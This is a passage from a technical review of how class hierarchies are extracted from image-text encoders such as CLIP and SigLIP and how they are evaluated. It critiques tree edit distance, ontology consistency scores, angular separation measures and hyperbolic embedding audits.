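If the difference remains after both checks, the two trees describe different properties of the model. When two classes have close vectors but are rarely confused, this suggests that the classes are compact and the model separates them well. If the model often confuses classes whose vectors are far apart, likely causes are widely scattered classes, pictures with several objects, or wrong labels. The tree from errors is then better for predicting the model's mistakes, and the tree from vectors is better for summarizing how it arranges its classes.

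Accuracy after training with each tree doesn't show which tree is right. On CIFAR-100, Kang and Lin report that the weight tree gives accuracy 0.9 points higher than the error tree with ResNet18, but about 0.3 points lower with WideResNet28.

The same comparison could help explain SigLIP's bird-deer node. If direct prediction with the same image centroids often confuses birds with deer, the grouping reflects an overlap that affects the model's answers. If it almost never does, the two centroids may be neighbours only because every class has a nearest one.

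## Trees from images, trees from text, and human taxonomies

Schwalbe and colleagues built an image tree and a text tree for each of their thirteen encoders and found that the two usually differ a great deal, even though contrastive training pulls pictures and their captions together. Image vectors give better predictions, with direct accuracy and the faithfulness ratio about 22 percentage points higher than with text vectors (standard deviation 13). Text trees match human taxonomies slightly better, scoring 0.015 higher on average (standard deviation 0.032) on a plausibility scale from 0 to 1.

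The text tree's advantage in plausibility is statistically significant (p < 0.002) but small and unreliable. If the differences follow a bell curve, the text tree scores lower than the image tree in about a third of the comparisons. The comparisons also aren't independent, since most of the encoders are versions of CLIP and all used the same classes and taxonomies.

### Counting the edits between two trees

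Schwalbe and colleagues measure how far apart two trees are with tree edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. The allowed changes are deleting a node (its children then move up to its parent), inserting a node, and renaming a leaf. Inner nodes have no names here, and the order of a node's children doesn't matter.

One can also define the distance by matching nodes of one tree with nodes of the other. *ReGroup* (2021), which compares ways of grouping the shapes in a drawing, gives the cost of a matching as

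cost = Σ r(v, w) + Σ d(u)

The first sum covers the matched pairs, where r is the penalty for renaming v to w, or zero if their labels are the same. The second covers the unmatched nodes of both trees, where d is the penalty for removing or adding a node. The edit distance is the smallest total over all permitted matchings.

Schwalbe and colleagues use a restricted version, in which groups that are separate in one tree must stay separate in the other. Each change counts as 1 by default, according to *Unordered Tree Edit Distance*, the documentation for edist, the software they used. To get a result between 0 and 1, they divide the total by what it would be if they deleted every node of one tree and inserted every node of the other.

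A tree that pairs cat with dog and automobile with truck has seven nodes (four leaves, two inner nodes and a root), so comparing it with another binary tree over the same classes involves 14 nodes. The table compares this tree with two alternatives. The last column counts the class triplets in which both trees join the same pair first.

| Alternative tree | Edits | Normalised distance | Triplets that agree |
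|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with automobile, dog with truck | 2 | 0.14 | 0 of 4 |
| Cat with dog, then automobile, then truck | 4 | 0.29 | 2 of 4 |

The tree with two absurd pairs is only two edits away, because renaming "dog" to "automobile" and "automobile" to "dog" produces it. The chain keeps cat and dog together but is four edits away. Deleting truck and the node above automobile and truck leaves automobile beside the cat-dog pair, and inserting a new root and a new truck leaf then completes the chain.

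Without the restriction, two edits would turn the original tree into the chain: deleting the automobile-truck node, then inserting a node above cat, dog and automobile. The restricted version forbids this because automobile and truck form a separate group in the original tree, but in the chain the smallest group containing both is the whole tree.

The unit costs are also the same for every renaming, so swapping cat with dog counts as much as swapping cat with truck. *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares topic hierarchies made by AI research agents with those of experts, also divides by the total number of nodes, but it counts a renaming for less if the two names are similar in meaning. A comparison of class trees could use the same rule.

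### Are the two trees further apart than random ones?

Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the distance between an encoder's image tree and its text tree ranges from 0.56 for the higher-resolution SigLIP to 0.65 for one of the CLIP models. For comparison, Schwalbe and colleagues generated random binary trees with the same leaves, 200 times for each number of leaves. The average distance between these random trees was about 0.35 for very few leaves and about 0.5 for 100 to 1,000, so Schwalbe and colleagues describe values above 0.5 as worse than random.

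The distance can't show that the image and text encoders organise the classes in opposite ways, because it depends heavily on the shapes of the trees. If two binary trees have the same shape, renaming leaves is always enough to turn one into the other. With n leaves, this takes at most n changes, and the two trees together have 4n − 2 nodes. The normalised distance is then at most n/(4n − 2), which is 0.263 for ten classes and almost exactly 0.25 for a thousand. Two trees of the same shape would therefore look much more similar than random trees, even if someone shuffled all the classes in one of them.

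An average distance of 0.56 or more is therefore possible only if many of the image and text trees have different shapes. If one tree is a long chain and the other is more balanced, the distance is large regardless of which classes each tree groups together. The depths of the extracted trees vary a lot, especially on ImageNet. Random trees may vary less, depending on how they are generated, and would then give a lower distance for reasons unrelated to meaning.

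The shuffling control described earlier would give a better baseline here too, because it keeps the shapes of both trees. If the real distance is well below the shuffled distances, the two encoders share some groups despite the different shapes. Biologists have a similar normalisation problem when they compare evolutionary trees. They often divide a distance by the largest value possible for any two trees with the same number of species, whereas *A strict upper bound for the partition distance and the cluster distance* derives the largest value for each particular pair of shapes.

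Robinson-Foulds, the tree distance biologists use most, counts the groups that occur in one tree but not the other. *Robust Analysis of Phylogenetic Tree Space* calls it crude because it gives no credit for groups that are almost identical, soon reaches its maximum, and changes a lot when a single group moves. It would suit extracted trees badly because moving one class from the bottom of a chain to the top changes every group in between, even though the other classes keep their order.

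A tree distance can reasonably combine shape and labels. *Mapping Phylogenetic Trees to Reveal Distinct Patterns of Evolution* presents one that does so deliberately, and uses it to map all 945 possible trees of six species. But triplet agreement is a more direct test of whether an encoder groups the same classes together in images as in text. If the classes are shuffled, its chance level is one third whatever the shapes of the trees.

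It would also help to measure the distance between two image trees built from different samples of pictures of the same classes. Only the distance between image and text trees beyond that amount would then need explaining.

### Scoring a tree against an ontology

A distance between two trees doesn't show which one is closer to human ideas. To judge that, Schwalbe and colleagues use three general-purpose ontologies (SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago), which are formal catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. They consider only the relations "is a kind of" and "is an instance of", and treat the two as the same. Existing mappings link WordNet's entries to all three ontologies, which also links the leaf classes to them.

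Large ontologies sometimes contain loops, in which A is a kind of B, B a kind of C, and C a kind of A. Schwalbe and colleagues break each loop by removing the link that leads back to a concept their search has already visited. The link they remove can depend on where the search starts, so the cleaned ontology depends partly on the procedure.

Their main plausibility measure is the hierarchical consistency score. For every node X of the extracted tree, let a(X) be the lowest common ancestor, in the ontology, of the leaf classes below X. For a node above cat and dog, this might be "carnivore". The score then compares each parent with each of its children:

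consistency = (1/|E|) Σ s(a(P), a(C)), summed over the edges from a parent P to a child C

E is the set of edges, and s is a score between 0 and 1. An edge scores 1 if both ends correspond to the same concept, and 0 if the ontology has no path down from the parent's concept to the child's. Schwalbe and colleagues give the example of an edge that puts "canine" above "equine", which scores 0 because horses aren't a kind of dog.

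Under this definition, however, that edge can't occur if the ontology is a tree. A parent's leaves always include its child's leaves. If the child covers horses and donkeys, the parent does too, so the parent's common ancestor must be "equine" or something above it, such as "mammal", and can't be "canine". The same holds for every edge of every possible class tree, including one that pairs frogs with trucks. Checking for a downward path can't reveal a bad grouping, because such a path always exists.

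The example would make sense if the encoder chose the node names, as in the naming step, where it could name a node above some horses "canine". It could also arise if concepts in the ontology can have several parents. Suppose cats and dogs are both carnivores and pets, and goldfish are pets but not carnivores. A node above all three gets the concept "pet", while the node above cat and dog might get "carnivore". The ontology has no path from "pet" down to "carnivore", so the edge scores zero even though the grouping is sensible. Such zeros result from the ontology's overlapping categories, not from a fault in the encoder.

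### What a jumbled tree would score

A score based only on whether a path exists would be perfect for every class tree compared with a tree-shaped ontology. Scores can therefore differ only because of path length, which can separate good trees from bad ones only weakly.

To see why, suppose a small ontology divides "thing" into "animal" (cat and dog) and "vehicle" (automobile and truck). If a path of d steps scores 1/(1 + 0.225d), a rule that Schwalbe and colleagues use for an alternative score described below, one step scores 0.82 and two steps score 0.69.

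| Tree | Two inner edges | Four leaf edges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with dog, automobile with truck | 0.82 each | 0.82 each | 0.816 |
| Cat with dog, then automobile, then truck | 1 and 0.82 | two at 0.82, two at 0.69 | 0.805 |
| Cat with automobile, dog with truck | 1 each | 0.69 each | 0.793 |

In the jumbled tree at the bottom, the common ancestor is "thing" both for cat and automobile and for dog and truck. Both nodes therefore correspond to the same concept as the root, so the inner edges get the full score because the groups are meaningless. The tree loses points only at the leaves. Four classes allow fifteen binary trees, which all score between 0.793 and 0.816. This range of 0.023 is not much larger than the published difference of 0.015 between text and image trees.

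The range widens with more classes. For 1,024 classes in a balanced ontology ten levels deep, the correct tree still scores 0.82, while a tree whose inner nodes all correspond to the root scores 0.65. A large difference in consistency on ImageNet would therefore be informative. But nearly half of a binary tree's edges are inner edges, and even the worst possible tree gets the maximum score on all of them, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

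Some of the published scores suggest that the measure has trouble distinguishing trees in practice too. The thirteen CIFAR-10 image trees have an average Yago score of 0.708, with no spread. Their SUMO and OpenCyc scores vary, so at least some of the trees differ even though their Yago scores are the same.

The bird dataset CUB is a more extreme case. Text trees over its 200 classes almost never lead to the right leaf, yet they score 0.982 against SUMO and 0.981 against OpenCyc. Trees built from images and text together score 1.0 against OpenCyc for every encoder. The scores are probably this high because general-purpose ontologies distinguish few bird species. If all 200 classes correspond to the single concept "bird", every edge connects that concept to itself, and every tree gets the top score. Schwalbe and colleagues list comparisons with specialised ontologies as future work, and these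 would be essential for CUB.

A shuffled control like the one Nguyen and colleagues used would show how serious the problem is for the other datasets, but Schwalbe and colleagues report no consistency scores for random or shuffled trees. Without those scores, we can't tell whether 0.88 against SUMO is close to human taxonomy or close to chance.

Schwalbe and colleagues also define an alternative, called cluster consistency, which tests the names. It compares the name P that the encoder gave a node with the common ancestor L of the classes below it:

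score = 1/(1 + k·d(P, L))

Here d is the number of steps between the two concepts in the ontology. The score is 1 if the concepts are the same and 0 if no path connects them. The factor k is about 0.225, so the score halves after four or five steps. Unlike hierarchical consistency, this measure can penalise a node above bird and deer for being called "avifaunal". A low score can therefore result from a bad group or a bad name, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

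### Text against images, dataset by dataset

Text trees do better on average, but the results are mixed. The table shows average hierarchical consistency over the thirteen encoders for eight of the twelve combinations of dataset and ontology.

| Dataset and ontology | Images | Images and text | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SUMO | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10, Yago | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
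| CIFAR-10, OpenCyc | 0.867 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100, SUMO | 0.788 | 0.837 | 0.840 |
| CUB, SUMO | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| CUB, Yago | 0.871 | 0.910 | 0.824 |
| CUB, OpenCyc | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, Yago | 0.775 | 0.797 | 0.795 |

Text trees outscore image trees most clearly on CIFAR-100, where they score 0.052 higher against SUMO. Scores there vary by only about 0.01 between encoders, so the gain holds for nearly all of them. The gain on ImageNet against Yago is smaller (0.019) but still several times the variation between encoders. On CIFAR-10, the differences are mostly no larger than that variation. On CUB, text trees do better against one ontology and worse against the other two.

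Even the clear gains may come partly from WordNet, whose definitions had already brought some of the human taxonomy into the text vectors. WordNet also supplies the mapping to the ontologies. The text trees' higher scores therefore don't prove that the text encoder learned a better taxonomy from captions.

A single encoder can also go against the trend. When Schwalbe and colleagues transformed FLAVA's image vectors to make their tree match its text tree, cat moved away from dog and towards frog, contrary to biological taxonomy.

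### The claimed trade-off with accuracy

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that there is a consistent trade-off between telling classes apart and arranging them as people do. Over all 156 runs, direct accuracy correlates negatively with hierarchical consistency, at −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc, all statistically significant. The faithfulness ratio also correlates negatively with consistency, at about −0.6 for SUMO and Yago.

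But the runs combine four datasets that differ in both difficulty and typical consistency. The averages for three of them show what this does to the correlation with Yago:

| Dataset | Direct accuracy | Consistency with Yago |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 0.709 |
| ImageNet | 67.5% | 0.789 |
| CUB | 49% | 0.868 |

Accuracy falls from row to row while consistency rises, so plotting these runs together produces a negative correlation even if the two are unrelated within each dataset. CIFAR-10 is easy to classify because its ten classes are very different, and CUB probably scores high on consistency because the ontologies contain little about birds. Neither fact implies that making an encoder more accurate makes its tree less plausible. SUMO shows the same contrast, with an average of 0.81 for CIFAR-10 and 0.98 for CUB.

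Leaving out CUB removes only part of the problem, because the other three datasets still differ in difficulty. In a separate analysis of 273 runs on those three, Schwalbe and colleagues found correlations of −0.37 for SUMO and −0.43 for Yago, but a nonsignificant −0.07 for OpenCyc. A fair calculation would measure the correlation separately for each combination of dataset and class vector type, then combine the results.

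The choice of plausibility measure can also reverse the conclusion, even with the same encoders, classes and ontology. With cluster consistency, which takes the node names into account, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with Yago over the 156 runs is +0.39.

Comparing encoders avoids the mixing because each was tested on the same datasets and types of class vector. The higher-resolution SigLIP has the best direct accuracy of the thirteen (80%) and the best consistency with SUMO (0.887) and Yago (0.793). Across the thirteen encoders' averages, accuracy correlates at +0.36 with SUMO consistency, +0.47 with Yago consistency and roughly zero with OpenCyc consistency. These figures don't establish the opposite rule, that better encoders have more plausible trees, because thirteen encoders are few and removing that one SigLIP model lowers the SUMO and Yago correlations to about +0.16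 each. Schwalbe and colleagues also remark that an encoder's accuracy is of little use for predicting its plausibility.

The results from combining images and text are further evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Compared with using images alone, averaging the image and text vectors slightly raises direct accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it raises consistency in every row of the earlier table for those two datasets. Both measures also improve slightly on CIFAR-10. CUB is the only dataset where accuracy falls while consistency rises.

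On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, replacing image class vectors with text ones lowers accuracy and raises consistency with a human ontology, at least against the ontologies in the table. Anyone who has to use one source or the other must therefore choose between accuracy and consistency. This difference between sources gives no reason to expect that training a more accurate encoder will make its class tree less plausible.

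### Whether a visual grouping is a fault

Even with a reliable plausibility score, it would be unclear whether a low value is bad. Schwalbe and colleagues treat plausibility as a desirable property of encoders for two reasons. First, unexpected groupings can reveal biases, as in their example of a model that groups men and women by hair. Second, people use class trees to understand models, which is harder when a node matches no familiar concept.

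There is also a practical argument for comparing the tree with a human taxonomy, which is that a group that makes no biological sense is more likely to rest on something accidental. If an encoder groups bird with deer because both appear among trees, the grouping may fail when the surroundings change, and a picture of a deer in a car park might land in a different part of the space. The comparison can give warning of such groups.

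The opposite view is that there is no reason to expect an image encoder to follow biology. Pictures show shape, colour and setting, and a tree that groups classes by these may describe the encoder well. Sharks and dolphins look alike, although sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals. An encoder that places them close together has captured a real similarity, which is useful to someone searching for pictures of grey animals with fins. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that similarities can separate classes accurately and still violate human expectations. They also describe an ontology as one perspective on a subject, so it is odd to treat a different perspective as an error.

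The two views conflict less if we separate similarities between objects from similarities between their surroundings. A shark and a dolphin would still look alike in front of a white wall, but the similarity between a bird and a deer might disappear without their usual backgrounds. Comparing the groupings with a human taxonomy can't distinguish these cases, because both count as wrong. The test with replaced backgrounds could distinguish them, and Schwalbe and colleagues suggest removing background bias from the images as a next step.

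Whether a grouping is acceptable also depends on its use. Grouping sharks with dolphins does no harm in a tool that sorts holiday photographs. But if the tool outputs "fish" whenever it cannot distinguish the two, it will label some dolphins as fish. The encoder's similarities are the same in both cases, and the error comes from giving a visual group the name of a biological one.

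## How much of the hierarchy comes from training

Even if an extracted tree matches a human taxonomy well, training may not be the reason. Photographs of ducks and geese look alike to begin with, because both show birds of a similar shape on water. To find out what training adds, one has to look for the hierarchy in an untrained encoder or in the pixels. Nguyen and colleagues did both, with a measure that doesn't involve clustering.

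### Closer to its own branch

They start from an existing taxonomy, such as WordNet, and give every concept in it a vector, including the broad ones. With images, the vector for "dog" is the average over pictures of all the breeds. With text, it is the encoding of a phrase such as "image of a dog". The vectors have hierarchical angular separation if every broad concept u is more similar to each of its descendants v than to any concept w on another branch:

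cos(h_u, h_v) > cos(h_u, h_w)

Ideally, each broad concept's vector is more similar to the vectors of all its descendants than to those of concepts on other branches. Real vectors rarely meet this condition everywhere, so Nguyen and colleagues compute a violation percentage. For each broad concept, they find the least similar descendant, then calculate the percentage of concepts on other branches that are at least as similar to the broad concept as that descendant.

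Suppose cat and dog point at 0 and 30 degrees, and automobile and truck at 50 and 80. The averages for "animal" and "vehicle" then point at 15 and 65 degrees. Each average is 15 degrees from its own two members and at least 35 from everything on the other branch, so there are no violations. If automobile pointed at 25 degrees instead, it would be only 10 degrees from "animal", closer than cat or dog. That would be a violation by one of the three concepts on the other branch (automobile, truck and "vehicle"), so the violation percentage for "animal" would be 33%.

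The chance level is well above 50%. If similarities were random, a concept on another branch would score higher in similarity than the less similar of two descendants two times in three, and higher than the least similar of nine descendants nine times in ten. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues ignore the 5% of descendants furthest away, which limits the effect of outliers but leaves the chance level high.

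### Pixels, untrained encoders and trained CLIP

They averaged the violation percentage over WordNet's broad concepts for four kinds of image vector. They then repeated the calculation with the control described earlier, which moves groups of leaves around the taxonomy.

| Image vectors | Violations with WordNet | Violations with shuffled taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
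| Trained CLIP | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Each raw-pixel vector consists of the 150,528 colour values of a resized picture. These vectors already follow WordNet far better than a shuffled taxonomy. Passing the pictures through an untrained encoder doesn't improve on this. The encoder's design also makes little difference, since six untrained designs scored between 27.6% and 29.6%.

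Each row needs its own shuffled control because the average of any group, even an arbitrary one, tends to lie near the group's members. This effect is larger for trained CLIP, probably because its class averages differ more from one another. Violations are about half as common as in the shuffled control for pixels and the untrained encoder, and about a tenth as common for trained CLIP. By this rough measure, about half of the possible improvement over a shuffled taxonomy exists before training, and training supplies most of the rest. But equal drops in violations may not mean equal amounts of hierarchy.

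A parent's vector and its descendants' vectors are normally computed from some of the same pictures, which is another source of error. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split each class's pictures into two halves and compared parents computed from one half with descendants computed from the other. Without the split, random vectors had only 1.19% violations, fewer than trained CLIP. Random vectors in 768 dimensions are almost at right angles, so even a small overlap in pictures makes a parent more similar to its own descendants than to anything else. The shuffled taxonomy also scored 1.19%, which reveals the problem, but without that comparison the low figure would have looked like evidence of a nearly perfect hierarchy. Overlap also raises the similarity between the inner nodes of an extracted tree and their descendants, because each inner node is the average of its children.

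The pattern also holds for CUB's birds with a biological taxonomy. Shuffling raised violations from 3.8% to 41.2% for trained CLIP and from 33.6% to 66.3% for an untrained encoder.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open why pixels follow WordNet's hierarchy at all. One plausible reason is that an average of raw pixels mostly records which colours appear where. Many sea animals appear against blue and many land animals against green or brown, so broad groups of animals would separate by background. If so, part of the hierarchy that exists before training reflects the animals' habitats rather than the kinds of animals they are.

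At every depth of WordNet, however, trained text encoders had few violations, while an untrained one had many more. The word "cat" doesn't indicate that cats resemble dogs more than trucks, so a text encoder has to learn this. The same pattern appeared with several sizes of CLIP, with SigLIP 2 and with MetaCLIP 2.

This makes an extracted text tree's agreement with WordNet better evidence of learning than an image tree's. An image tree needs an untrained encoder as a control, but all thirteen encoders that Schwalbe and colleagues tested were pretrained. Their text trees could use the same control, because an untrained text encoder may still place two descriptions close together if both contain the words "motor vehicle".

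Having few violations doesn't guarantee that clustering would find the taxonomy. In the example with no violations, dog and automobile are only 20 degrees apart, closer than any other pair. Clustering merges them first, so neither "animal" nor "vehicle" appears in the tree. Nguyen and colleagues take WordNet's groups as given and check where each group's average lies, whereas clustering must find the groups from distances between leaves. A tree extracted from trained CLIP could therefore differ a good deal from WordNet, even though CLIP's violation rate is only 2.95%.

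### How captions pass the order on to text

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of how text could acquire the order. They hold the image vectors fixed and give each concept k a text vector a_k that can move freely. As mentioned earlier, a picture's caption in this model may be any name on the path to its class. In the simplest version, training rewards similarity between a text vector and the pictures it captions, penalises similarity to other pictures, and penalises long vectors. The best text vector is then

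a_k = (a positive number) × (z̄_k − ξ_k z̄)

Here z̄_k is the average vector of the pictures captioned k, and z̄ is the average over all pictures. The positive number changes only the length of a_k, so it doesn't affect cosine similarity. Each text vector therefore points in the direction from the overall image average to its concept's image average. If captions use "dog" equally often for every breed, z̄_k for k = "dog" is close to the average of the whole dog subtree. If the image averages have hierarchical angular separation, the text vectors tend to have it too.

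The subtracted term pushes every text vector away from the average image. The factor ξ_k is larger for concepts that appear in fewer captions, so their names move further. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this push explains why CLIP's images and text occupy separate regions of the space.

Their theorem limits how much the push and random variation among pictures can disrupt the order. Let D be the largest total disturbance to any concept's vector, and ρ the length of the shortest image average. If D is less than ρ/4, then with high probability a concept's violation percentage in text is at most the percentage of other-branch concepts that violate the order in images or come within 8D/ρ of doing so. They prove a similar result for the softmax loss that CLIP uses, but only if the penalty on long vectors is strong enough.

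Unlike this model, CLIP trains both encoders together, fixes every vector's length at 1 instead of penalising length, and produces text vectors with a network that can't move each concept independently. Real captions also don't use a broad name equally often for everything it covers. Caption usage matters even in the theory, where concepts that never appear in a caption all get the same text vector and so can't be ordered.

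The theorem's condition also fails for real image vectors. Nguyen and colleagues checked an untrained encoder, OpenAI's CLIP and an OpenCLIP model, and the margin 8D/ρ exceeded 2 for all three. Two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these encoders. The theorem allows for disturbances in any direction, but the push away from the average picture moves all the text vectors along the same line, and its effects largely cancel.

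They therefore computed the best text vectors directly from the formula, using real image vectors and ImageNet's class sizes. They then repeated the calculation after shuffling the broad captions among the images, keeping each caption's frequency the same.

| Image encoder | Violations in images | In text, correct captions | In text, shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.6% | 27.1% | 61.6% |
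| OpenAI CLIP | 2.95% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 2.4% | 8.4% | 54.2% |

The last column is strong evidence that matching captions to the right pictures transfers the order to text. The transfer is imperfect, though, since text violations are more than three times as common as image violations for the two trained encoders. The text vectors also come from the formula, not from CLIP's own text encoder.

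An experiment with real training supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues trained both encoders of a small CLIP model from scratch on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, varying the captions. Text violations were lowest when captions came from every level of WordNet. They fell less when captions named only the leaf class, and stayed high when the researchers shuffled the broad names among pictures. The leaf-only result is relevant to CLIP because its web captions use moderately specific names more often than broad ones.

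The largest measured change in the images, a drop in violations from 27.9% to 2.95% with training, remains unexplained. A theory with fixed image vectors can't describe this change. If the image vectors stay as they were in the untrained encoder, the text ends up with 27.1% violations. Nguyen and colleagues also analyse a single update of the images after the text. This update gives all pictures with the same caption the same vector, which averages out some of their variation, but they don't claim that it accounts for the improvement.

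### Order from general to specific

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two related concepts is more general. *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2024) determines this by measuring each concept's distance from a third point, called the root. The root is the text vector of an empty caption, chosen because an empty caption could accompany almost any picture. General descriptions should lie near the root and specific ones further away.

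They judge whether one description implies another by an angle. For a general description at e and a specific one at e′, they compare the direction from the root r to e with the direction from e to e′:

angle = arccos(cos(e − r, e′ − e))

A small angle means that the specific description lies further from the root along roughly the same line. For example, if the root is at (0, 0), "animal" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (3, 1), the angle is 27 degrees from "animal" to "cat" and 172 degrees from "cat" to "animal", so the measure distinguishes the two directions.

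For their main test, Alper and Averbuch-Elor built HierarCaps, a collection of pictures with four captions each, ordered from general to specific. One example runs from "animal" through "goat" and "goat on island" to a full sentence about a goat eating leaves. Language models wrote the shorter captions, and the researchers corrected the 1,000 test items by hand. They ranked each picture's captions by distance from the root and compared the ranking with the intended order. The score is 1 for a perfect order, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

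The base-size CLIP model scored 0.89 without extra training, meaning it ordered about one pair in 18 wrongly. After the researchers fine-tuned its text encoder on 73,000 caption hierarchies, it scored 0.99. MERU, a model with hyperbolic vectors designed to represent this kind of order, scored 0.79. MERU was also much worse at ordinary matching of captions to pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its geometry.

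Caption length makes the 0.89 less impressive. In 72% of the test items, the first two captions have the same number of words. If the later captions are always longer, sorting by word count puts five of the six pairs in order and leaves one tie, for an average score of 0.83. Alper and Averbuch-Elor checked the fine-tuned model on items where either the first two or the last two captions had similar lengths, and the results barely changed. But the other captions in those items could still differ in length, and the check didn't cover CLIP before fine-tuning.

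Tests on single words avoid this problem, but their results are less consistent. HyperLex is a set of word pairs that people rated by how far one word is a kind of the other. The angle's correlation with these ratings was 0.44 for base-size CLIP but only 0.06 for the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. A method trained specifically for this task reaches 0.69.

The ordering score can also be high in a model that doesn't connect text with pictures. Alper and Averbuch-Elor trained a text encoder from random weights on their caption hierarchies, using their own loss. The encoder scored 0.93 for order, better than pretrained CLIP, but almost never matched a caption to the right picture. So a good general-to-specific order is weak evidence that an encoder groups visual classes sensibly.

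A tree clustered from leaves doesn't use this order, since its leaves are all specific classes. Checking that each inner node lies closer to the root than its children do is nearly worthless as validation when the nodes are made by averaging, because averaging itself tends to move a node towards the root. By the formula given earlier for a group's score, the node's similarity to the root is its members' average similarity divided by the length of their mean, which is less than 1. Suppose two classes each have a similarity of 0.6 to the root and 0.5 to each other. Their mean has length 0.87, so the parent's similarity to the root is 0.69, whether the classes are cat and dog or frog and truck. Checking the text vector of a word such as "mammal" would be a real test, because averaging doesn't determine its position.

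### Whether curved space carries the hierarchy

Hyperbolic models are designed to place general concepts near the centre of a curved space and specific ones further out. The room in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. Each concept should also have a cone pointing outwards that contains its more specific concepts. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, the audit mentioned earlier, examines whether three families of image-text models (MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP) use these features.

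The released models barely use the curvature, because their vectors stay within a region of the curved space small enough to be almost flat. How much distances are distorted depends on u = √c · ρ, where c is the curvature and ρ is the length of a vector. The distortion is 10% at u = 0.84, but the largest u in the released models was 0.37, where the distortion is about 2%. When the researchers retrained the models with a much lower minimum curvature, the curvature fell and the vectors mostly grew longer, but u stayed around 0.2.

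The cones do little to separate general concepts from specific ones. In these models, a cone's half-angle is

half-angle = arcsin(min(1, 0.2/u))

The cone's half-angle is 30 degrees at u = 0.4, which would exclude most directions. At u = 0.2 or below, it is 90 degrees, so the cone covers everything on the outer side of the concept. The text cones were this wide in every family, so very few pairs violate them, even though the model may not have learned which concept includes which.

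According to *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, the training loss for the cones encourages the curvature to fall, because lowering it widens all the cones at once and removes violations without the model learning any order. In the paper's runs, this loss pushed the curvature down throughout its fall. Removing the loss only delayed the fall by about 2,600 to 2,800 steps, so it speeds up the fall but isn't the only cause.

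The researchers also tested directly whether specific concepts have longer vectors than general ones. They compared each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes with its superclass, then repeated the comparison with random pairings. If all specific names have slightly longer vectors than all general ones, random pairs will also look well ordered. No released hyperbolic model did detectably better with the true pairs than with the random ones. The test reliably detects a difference of about 13.5 percentage points but could miss smaller ones. HierarCaps has no such control, so MERU's score of 0.79 there may reflect a general difference between short and long captions.

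Other tests still showed some weak order. In MERU, vector length differed slightly between general and specific concepts within the same branch. The researchers also searched for increasingly general concepts within the correct branch, with one threshold for weak order and another for usable order, both set in advance. All four models met the threshold for weak order, but none met the one for usable order. When the search covered the whole hierarchy, only one model met even the threshold for weak order.

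Most of the measurable taxonomy is in the angles between embeddings. For CIFAR-100's classes, cosine distances in MERU correlated at 0.49 with WordNet distances, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary CLIP model of the same size. Adding differences in vector length explained only another 0.1% of the variation. The highest correlation, 0.51, came from a retrained HyCoCLIP whose curvature ended at about 0.009, far below the minimum of 0.1 set for the released version. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* notes that this test is limited to leaf classes. Vector length could still distinguish "dog" from "animal" without helping to distinguish dog from cat.

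This limit matters little for an extracted tree, which also starts from leaf classes. Clustering by cosine distance ignores vector length, but this should lose little information about how these models group their classes. For the same reason, a hyperbolic design alone doesn't justify more trust in the tree's upper levels.

The researchers also averaged the vectors of all the leaf classes under a broad concept, much as one does for the inner nodes of an extracted tree, and used the average to search for pictures of that concept. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when all the right pictures come first. For broad concepts, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP scored 0.33 to 0.34, while MERU and ordinary CLIP scored 0.18 to 0.19. MERU is hyperbolic, like HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, so curvature doesn't explain the difference. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP also learned from captions for separate regions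 of each picture, which may have helped, but the researchers didn't separate the effect of these captions from that of other differences in training.

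## Changing the model to fit a tree

If a class tree describes an encoder badly, one can change the model to fit the tree. Wan and colleagues' tree supervision loss does this for ordinary classifiers, and other researchers have tried it with image-text encoders. The tree then describes the changed model, not the original. That may be enough for someone building a new product, who can use the changed model from the start. It is little help to an auditor who wants to know why an encoder already in use labelled past images as it did.

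### Moving the embeddings

Schwalbe and colleagues leave the encoder itself alone and add a small network after it that moves its vectors. They begin by deciding how far apart every two training pictures should be. For pictures x and x′ from classes C and C′, the target distance is

target = 2·d(x, x′) + t(C, C′) − 2·d(C, C′)

The first term is the cosine distance between the two pictures, which preserves some of the original arrangement. The second is the number of steps between their classes in the desired tree, rescaled so that the longest path equals the largest distance between two class centroids. The third removes the old distance between the centroids. Of the 27 combinations of weights tested, 2, 1 and 2 worked best.

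UMAP, the compression method mentioned earlier, then shifts the encoder's vectors until their neighbourhoods fit these target distances. Here it keeps the number of dimensions the same, and it rescales the vectors to length 1 after every step. This gives new positions only for the training pictures, so a network with two hidden layers learns the mapping from old vectors to new ones and applies it to everything else.

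To test the method, Schwalbe and colleagues swapped two leaves, such as automobile and frog, in an encoder's own CIFAR-10 tree and tried to move the vectors so that clustering would produce the altered tree. They used 2,500 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, and ran each of ten random swaps three times. To measure progress, they turned each tree into a table of path lengths between classes and compared it with the target tree's table. In the results below, a remaining distance of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match.

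| Encoder | Remaining distance | Accuracy with text vectors | Accuracy with image centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 0.59 | 75.3% → 57.9% | 80.4% → 70.1% |
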